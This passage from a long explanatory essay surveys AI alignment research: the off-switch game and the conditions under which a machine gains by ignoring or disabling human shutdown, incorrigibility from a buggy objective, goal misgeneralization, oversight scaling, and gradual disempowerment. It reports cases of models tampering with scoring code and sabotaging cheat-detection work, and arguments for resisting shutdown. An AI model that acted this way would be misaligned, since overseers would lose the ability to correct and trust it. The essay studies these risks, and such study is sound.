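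In the paper's example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes people act this way would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to teach the robot and gains about 4. The teaching and the learning both follow from the shared reward, without anyone programming them in.

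Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also proved that the machine can act optimally while tracking only the current state of the world and its probabilities for θ. This makes the problem much easier than most games with hidden information, though realistic cases remain very hard to compute.

### The off-switch game

Later in 2016 the same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a machine is considering one action, worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine doesn't. The machine can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. Both players receive the following payoff:

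| Machine's move | Person would switch it off | Person would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person lets the machine proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting gives the machine the good outcomes without the bad ones. The expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], and the best the machine can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is strictly larger whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. A machine in this position gains by leaving its off switch alone, even if it is very confident that its plan is good.

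Here is an example with numbers. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The machine should defer, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 9(1 − e) − 0.5e, or 9 − 9.5e. Once e exceeds about 5%, this falls below 8.5, the value of acting without deferring, so a machine designed only to serve the person's interests does better by ignoring the person.

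The threshold depends heavily on the machine's beliefs, as the same calculation shows for other numbers.

| Chance the action is good | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Act at once | Defer to a perfect person | Deferring stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.3% errors |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.5% errors |
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 4 | 9 | 35.7% errors |

A machine that calculates a risk of large loss will defer even to a very unreliable supervisor, but one that is nearly certain of its own judgment will defer only to a supervisor who makes almost no mistakes. This is worrying because people most need to be able to stop a machine when it is overconfident.

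Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper models this with a number β (beta) for how erratic the person is. The probability of approval is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With a β of 2, the person in the example above wrongly blocks the good action less than 1% of the time and wrongly approves the bad one about 8% of the time. Deferring is then worth 8.90, so the machine should still defer. With a β of 5, the error rates rise to 12% and 27%, deferring is worth 7.79, and the machine should act alone.

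Sometimes this is what people would want. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if a machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer equals σ² times a measure of how closely the person's choices track U, minus |μ| times the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The incentive is stronger when the machine is uncertain and its supervisor is sensible, and weaker when the machine is confident. If the person's choices are unrelated to U, the first term is zero, and the machine has reason to avoid shutdown if it expects its action to do good.

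Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want defers readily but isn't much use. "The Off-Switch Game" found that this loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight will be harder to maintain for more complicated decisions. The paper also noted a limitation that critics later emphasized. In the game, the person's decision is the only evidence about U, the value of the machine's action to that person. A machine with another source of evidence might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

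### When deference fails

The result is a theorem, so the dispute is over whether its assumptions would hold for a real machine. *The Off-Switch Game* showed that human error can remove the incentive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed that even a small chance of error can make it rational for a machine to act without consulting a human. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead him, he should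 book without asking. This could happen if she lies, deceives herself or is misheard. Neth also questioned whether advanced machines would always value learning, since that depends on their maximising expected utility and being certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a sensible machine would have some doubt that its updates will be correct.

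The game also assumes that the machine loses nothing by asking. In the example with +10 and −5, a machine that loses more than 0.5 by interrupting someone does better to act without asking.

Carey's objection is more serious because it concerns a machine with a bug. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine scores the −50 as +54. The faulty machine still learns from what the person tells it, but it scores the risky action as either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. This harms the person in 5% of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game across all games, while the most the person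 can win in any game is 2.

If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, the person can instruct it cautiously and expect 0.9 per game. The problem returns if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey concluded that a shutdown button is for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He recommended a small, separate module that engineers can verify. I find this persuasive. It leaves the theorem intact but means that the theorem offers the least protection when people most need the switch.

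*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, found another gap by dropping the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is old or new, and only the machine knows whether the deletion code is the old or new type. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely.

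If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Both therefore do better when the machine sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues proved that the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the machine less, sometimes make the machine defer less often. This is harmless in the model because the person benefits. In practice, someone watching a machine bypass its supervisor can't easily tell whether the machine has good private information or a fault like the one in Carey's example.

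The longest-running objection concerns a machine that has finished learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* states it, and a later blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), prints a debate about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't, so it loses that reason once it has learned all it can from them. If it foresees this, it might do better to resist shutdown now, keep studying people until it has nothing left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. Nobody could then correct those conclusions if they were wrong.

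Russell replied that a machine can become certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start, which they should never do. As long as it remains uncertain, he argued, it has reason to ask permission and act cautiously. He added that if it ended up very slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than without it. Yudkowsky answered that a machine will stop learning, even if it is still uncertain, once more evidence isn't worth gathering. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave it far from human values at that point, with disastrous results.

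Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a machine with a bad enough model of human preferences won't let people switch it off, but they disagree about whether careful designers would build one. Russell's answer requires designers to include people's true preferences among the possibilities the machine considers from the start. It is hard to see how they could check this, because human preferences change from day to day and often contradict one another. Yudkowsky is certain that every known rule would fail disastrously, but nobody has proved that. Uncertainty about human preferences still seems worth having, since *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when people are fallible, a machine without it will disable its off switch.

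### Language models and the attempt to scale up

Developers don't usually train language models as players in assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards answers they rate highly.

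RLHF partly resembles Russell's proposal in that the objective comes from human behaviour rather than from a programmer. But the model's reward depends on whether an answer pleases the rater, so a convincing wrong answer can score higher than an honest admission of failure. RLHF also usually scores one reply at a time, so it does little to reward asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so deceiving them does not increase it.

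Russell's theory also may not fit these models well. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. This weakens Russell's first premise, because a model trained to score well may not have a high score as its own objective. It also weakens his remedy, because engineers have no obvious place in the design to add uncertainty about human preferences.

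Some developers use uncertainty about rewards for another purpose. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a training method that estimates how uncertain its predictions of people's ratings are, then collects ratings on the answers from which it would learn most. Its authors think this could cut the human feedback needed by a factor of 1,000. Needing less feedback is useful, but the method does not by itself make the finished model more likely to defer to people.

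Until recently, nobody could solve a large assistance game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required, but experiments still used fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by a Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan, used about 10^400 possible goals.

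The researchers used a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. They first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which failed completely. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then adapted AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Their version uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then searches for moves that would help given those predictions.

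In simulation, a model of a human builder needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the new assistant, which built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and saved almost no work. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from correction. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

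This is an advance, since people had largely written off assistance games as impossible to compute. It is narrower evidence for Russell's safety argument, because the researchers compared the assistant only with imitation, as they couldn't easily apply RLHF to the game, and the assistant had no off switch to disable. The paper does hint at the danger in one experiment, where the team rewarded an assistant only for its own building. They warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

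Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have reason to ask questions and little reason to bluff. I have doubts about the judge because it would score the result against a written description of the task. This brings back the problem Russell began with, since the reward would leave out anything missing from that description.

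*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine can watch a perfectly rational person and still not learn what they want. If two goals call for the same action, seeing that action can't make the machine certain which goal is right. The proposed solution, which builds on the paperclip example, is for the person to choose actions that teach the machine what they want, and for the machine to interpret those actions as teaching.

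### Russell in 2026

In 2019 Russell described the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable" and wrote mainly for other researchers, who he thought could rebuild the foundations of their field. By 2026 he was speaking mostly to governments. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, he told the news agency AFP that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a total dereliction of duty. He feared companies would build systems that could overpower their creators, with human civilisation as "collateral damage".

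Russell's warnings still rest on his argument about objectives, but he has added one about competition. According to Bove, Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm but that none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. If so, a better design such as an assistance game won't be enough, because any company that paused to rebuild its systems would fall behind, and only governments could slow all of them at once. In June he went further and said that humanity was already losing control of the technology, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

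The case for regulation depends on Russell's reading of the AI race, not on whether assistance games work. That reading includes his belief about what the chief executives privately want, which outsiders can't check.

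## Younger faculty at MIT, Cambridge, Berkeley and Toronto, 2020 to 2026

Russell often argued from small examples such as the coffee robot. Around 2020, several younger researchers who shared his concern became professors and studied it through theorems and experiments of the kind that machine-learning conferences publish. Jacob Steinhardt started at Berkeley in 2019, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger joined MIT and Cambridge in 2021. David Duvenaud had taught at Toronto since 2016 and came to the subject later. Max Tegmark, a physicist who had been at MIT much longer, wanted companies to quantify the danger.

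### The proxy objective theorem

Russell's argument begins with the premise that designers always leave something out of a machine's objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission is disastrous. They did the work at Berkeley and first presented it in 2020, before Hadfield-Menell moved to MIT.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each thing a person values. More of anything on the list is better, and a function U gives the state's overall value to the person. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. Each amount also has a minimum. The machine's proxy objective counts only some of the amounts, and the machine keeps raising its score as far as the limits allow.

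If the machine settles in a final state, every good the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted good slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

This may or may not hurt anyone. The main theorem says that the machine will eventually push overall value below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

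1. For every level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted good has a low enough floor, so that losing it can do enough damage.

The boundedness condition holds, for example, when each good requires at least some minimum amount of resources, the goods contribute separately to value and to resource use, and the value of putting more resources into any one good shrinks towards zero as its amount grows.

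In an example with two goods, a video site cares about watch time, x, and its viewers' well-being, y. Zero is an ordinary level of each, and negative numbers are worse than ordinary. Because attention is limited, x + y can't exceed 4. Overall value is U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y). The site starts with x = 0 and y = 4, and its software maximises only watch time.

| Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Overall value (U) |
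|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The proxy works well at first, and judged by the first two rows alone, the software is a success. By the third row the gains are gone. After that, each unit of well-being lost roughly doubles the damage, and the extra watch time adds almost no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a larger example with advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the designers put in the proxy, the site eventually ended up worse off than it began.

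Both conditions matter. If well-being could never fall below 1, the software would stop at x = 3 and y = 1, where value is 1.38, higher than at the start. If overall value were simply x + y, trading one good for the other would not reduce it, so the omission would be harmless. People can't swap health or freedom for entertainment without limit, so the boundedness condition seems realistic. The assumption that anyone would leave a machine to optimise the same proxy indefinitely is more doubtful.

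Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave every omitted good unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but engineers would have to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. In the example, watch time is the right thing to maximise at the start, because a little more of it is worth 16 times as much as a little more well-being. At x = 2 and y = 2 they are worth the same, and the site should stop. Revising the proxy works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. The machine must also let people change its objective, which is the problem that the off-switch game addresses.

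Machines often exploit loopholes in their objectives, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most documented cases are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective, but they argue that this will change as machines become more capable. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there whatever its objective, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable machine that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The result covers objectives that a machine learns from human ratings.

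It doesn't cover machines that developers train to imitate approved actions. Imitation has a drawback, though, since nobody can demonstrate a cure for cancer that hasn't been found. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting a machine's capability by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

Both proofs describe ideal optimisers, so neither shows how close current models are to the dangerous range. Current models do exploit proxies. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research engineering tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed or scored its work. This fits the theory's premise that a proxy stops matching its purpose when it is optimised hard. The cheating only invalidated a few test scores, so it is not evidence of catastrophe.

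Hadfield-Menell has not become a campaigner, and in 2026 he was still presenting alignment as a research problem.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the theorem, designers give the machine the wrong objective. Krueger's Cambridge group is known for an experiment in which the machine learned the wrong goal even though the objective was right. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10.

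The program trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The program generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the hazards as skilfully as before.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same points, so the reward didn't favour either. Going right was apparently easier to learn. A program that got stuck in the new levels would have been less worrying, because an incompetent machine does limited damage.

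The group also checked what the program was pursuing. When they made the end wall passable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest value when the character was touching the wall. The two parts had learned different goals, and neither goal was the coin. The coin still had some effect, since the program picked it up somewhat more often than it would have by chance.

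Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, which is to let the program keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

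The fix was harder in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, so the mouse learned to go there. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The researchers could use all these remedies because they had planted the flaw and knew what to vary. Engineers who train a large model on much of the internet have no list of the things that happened to coincide in its training. Sometimes there is no right answer. In another maze, the group trained the mouse to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, but its training had not established whether it should follow colour or shape.

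The CoinRun experiment is strong evidence that a correct reward does not guarantee a correct goal, but weak evidence about power-seeking machines, because a program that always runs to the right needn't be planning anything. The paper distinguishes its finding from the idea that a model might develop an internal planner with its own aims.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a language model that it had told about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained on real tests where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. When researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The experiment also involved a second problem, loopholes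 in the tests, but like CoinRun, it shows that what a system learns from a reward can depend on details its designers might not think to control.

Krueger contributed less to the CoinRun paper than people often assume. The project grew out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings new researchers together, and Krueger joined after the first version had appeared. He proposed the formal definition and the experiment with the spread-out cheese, and wrote much of the version published in 2022. He has since moved further into politics than anyone else in this section. He helped set up research at the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023 and now campaigns for a moratorium. In August 2026 he predicted doomsday within a decade or sooner.

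### More is different

Researchers could fix the CoinRun failure because it appeared in a test. Jacob Steinhardt gave a reason to think that tests on today's systems may miss problems in future ones. His blog series, *More Is Different for AI*, takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together.

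Steinhardt pointed out that machine learning had already changed in kind several times as systems grew, and he expected more changes. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) wrote that such changes bring new capabilities that nobody designed or intended, which appear "simply as a result of scaling". He concluded that researchers should take thought experiments about future systems seriously, alongside what they know of current systems and of people. This was a defence of arguments like Russell's, which many machine-learning researchers dismissed for lack of data.

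Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues gave the idea a testable definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning, where models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sharpness might come from how researchers score results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection that pass-or-fail measures such as exact accuracy show jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably. For example, a model working out a sum with a ten-digit answer might get each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, but receive credit only if all ten are right.

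| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on single digits still gets nearly all of these sums wrong, so it seems almost useless at them. If it then reaches 99%, it gets nearly all of them right.

Schaeffer's objection weakens the claim that abilities appear abruptly, but it does much less to weaken the claim that matters most for Steinhardt's argument, that larger models can do things smaller ones can't. Pass-or-fail scoring is also often the right way to measure danger. An AI agent breaking into a bank's network has to get every step right, and it may steal nothing if it completes only nine steps out of ten. The danger could therefore jump even while the underlying skill rises smoothly. The objection is still somewhat reassuring,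 because someone who measured the underlying skill might see the jump coming.

Recent work hasn't settled how often that is possible. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says that larger models are predictably better overall, but that nobody can predict which abilities will appear or when. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accepts that some of the famous jumps disappear under a smoother measure, and notes that several researchers use "emergent" for any ability that nobody trained a model to have. An ability can be emergent in that sense without appearing suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too. If that is right, sudden changes aren't limited to large models, and researchers can study them with little compute.

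Steinhardt's prediction that scaling up AI systems would produce unplanned abilities has held up well. Whether these abilities appear suddenly depends on what people measure, but his advice to think beyond current systems applies even if they appear gradually.

In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining how AI models behave. He has focused on measurement and has not campaigned for a halt.

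### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if machines never do anything their designers didn't want. Krueger and Duvenaud are two of the six authors. A version of the paper appeared at one of the main machine-learning conferences as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

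Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence of both kinds.
4. Where the economy or the state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
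5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies buy political influence.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect decisions, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. For over a century, about 60% of America's national income has gone to workers, who then spend it, so firms make what people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This need is weaker in oil states, where a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way.

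Their argument about culture is less familiar. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but an ideology that killed all its followers would have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems also produce and pass on ideas, they could keep spreading such an ideology after its human followers were dead.

This could happen without anyone intending it, because companies that insist on human decisions lose business to competitors that let AI decide. Duvenaud said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it. Trying to use one system to repair another can make things worse. For example, if the state supports everyone AI has put out of work, citizens come to rely on the state for their income just as it stops depending on them.

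Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in where the economy or the government is going. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The main objection is that this describes some people losing power to others, not humanity losing power to machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that once went to workers will go to the human owners of capital. Honest, superintelligent advisers would warn the leaders of the most powerful governments and AI companies before they lost control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. The probable result is an extreme concentration of power. The essay guesses that everyone losing power with alignment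 solved is about ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that a slow problem gives people time to respond, and that letting well-aligned AI make decisions might be good.

Duvenaud agrees that aligned advisers are the best reason for hope. He doubts they will be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. He also thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI that would help them organise against the government. He thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence followed by something faster, such as a coup.

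Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants could easily take part in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while one that reliably served humanity as a whole would try to stop it. But the objection has force even on the narrower meaning. Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly how ordinary citizens could lose their influence, and much less convincingly how the people at the top would lose theirs. Their paper is therefore a better argument about inequality of power than about the end of human power, though the difference may not matter much to citizens with no influence.

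Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist a smooth slide into powerlessness. The scenario includes many ways for the trend to reinforce itself but hardly any for it to provoke resistance, as new technologies often have. Resistance makes such a slide less likely, but this isn't reassuring, since Jedlička expects serious social conflict that might begin before very advanced AI exists.

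So far there is little data on either side. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of national income that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If these figures rose for years while ordinary people's political influence held steady, the argument would look much weaker.

Duvenaud is now among the most pessimistic of these professors. He spent an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's alignment team, according to Forethought. In July 2025 he helped run a workshop on what a stable society after AGI might look like, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Wiblin, who interviewed him that August, reports that Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is broader than extinction.

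### A number for losing control

Duvenaud's figure is a personal judgment. In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a superintelligence before building one, saying it wasn't enough to feel good about it. He named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Compton recalled that the project went ahead only after calculations put the chance of a bomb destroying the world at slightly under three in a million. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to AGI above 90%.

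In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (April 2025), Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. They had language models play games such as Mafia, where some players hide their identity, and a coding game in which one model hides a malicious flaw and another looks for it. They estimated that when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, 14% in Mafia and 10% in the coding game.

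The spread of these figures is one reason to doubt that companies could calculate a single number. Turning a success rate in Mafia into a probability of losing control of the world requires many further assumptions, such as how far ahead the strongest system will be, how many safeguards it must defeat and whether people could recover from one failure. The system doesn't exist, so nobody has measured these, and modest changes to the assumptions could move the probability from very low to very high.

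Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more general objection in 2024. A probability can be based on records of similar events, as an insurer's is, or on a well-tested theory. They argued that neither exists for AI extinction, so any estimate is only personal judgment, and that giving it as a number makes it look more exact than it is.

The comparison with Compton arguably supports them. The bomb's designers could use known physics to compare the energy that a fire in the atmosphere would produce with the energy it would lose. They concluded in their report that the fire would die out, and they gave no probability. Compton gave his figure in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959.

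Tegmark's demand could still be useful if companies had to publish their reasoning along with the number, because outsiders could then see which safeguards a company was relying on and test them. A percentage alone would be of little use, since every company has a reason to report a low one. Tegmark's institute did not wait for the calculations before calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in its October 2025 statement.

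## Why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Stuart Russell and David Krueger, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were mostly not worried about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had done as much as anyone to develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. Both changed their minds in the months after the release. Hinton's reasons were mainly about how machines learn, while Bengio wrote more about how those machines could go wrong.

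### Hinton's two kinds of intelligence

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, according to MIT Sloan, and he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains.

In 2022 Hinton was studying how to run neural networks on cheap analog hardware, which would use far less electricity. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Analog chips all differ slightly, so weights that suit one chip are useless on another. Hinton called this "mortal" computation because, as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him, "it dies with the hardware". Digital computers use much more power, but engineers can copy a model's weights exactly onto any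 number of them. By early 2023 Hinton had decided that this ability to copy mattered far more than the extra energy use.

Identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on medical records would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on legal cases would lower it by 0.02 in the other. Each copy instead applies the average change, +0.01, and ends up at 0.51. Once they average the changes to every other weight in the same way, both copies have learned from both sets of data, although each trained on only one.

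People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strength of a connection in a teacher's brain would be useless in a student's. The teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to learn to give similar answers. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, called education "a slow and painful process". A sentence carries roughly 100 bits. If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, one exchange of weights between copies carries 16 trillion bits, as much as about 160 billion sentences.

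Hinton was also struck by how much information language models stored for their size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest models of early 2023 had perhaps a trillion, yet they stored far more facts than any one person knows. He concluded that backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce an error, might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

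This explains well how a model can know more than any person. But counting bits overstates the advantage, because many weight changes are tiny or redundant, and one good sentence can save someone years of work. People also learn from much less material. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text.

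"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton told MIT Technology Review (quoted in Fortune, 2023). News of his resignation as a vice-president at Google broke on 1 May 2023. According to Time, he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, not in protest against Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Later that month he gave a public lecture at Cambridge, co-hosted by the university's engineering department (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, 2023). Eleven years earlier, the warnings at Cambridge had come from a philosopher, an astronomer and an entrepreneur.

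### From smarter to dangerous

The comparison with brains doesn't explain why a machine that learns faster would harm anyone. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Hinton even saw a reason for hope in digital minds, which he said should be less prone to religion and war because they don't die and didn't evolve (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). Yann LeCun also finds it reassuring that AI didn't evolve.

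Hinton's argument that AI is dangerous is nearly the same as the one Russell made years earlier with the example of a coffee robot. Hinton says that even if nobody misuses it, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He adds the claim that machines will probably soon be better learners than people. Someone who accepts that claim but doubts that AI systems will pursue their own goals has little reason to share his fear.

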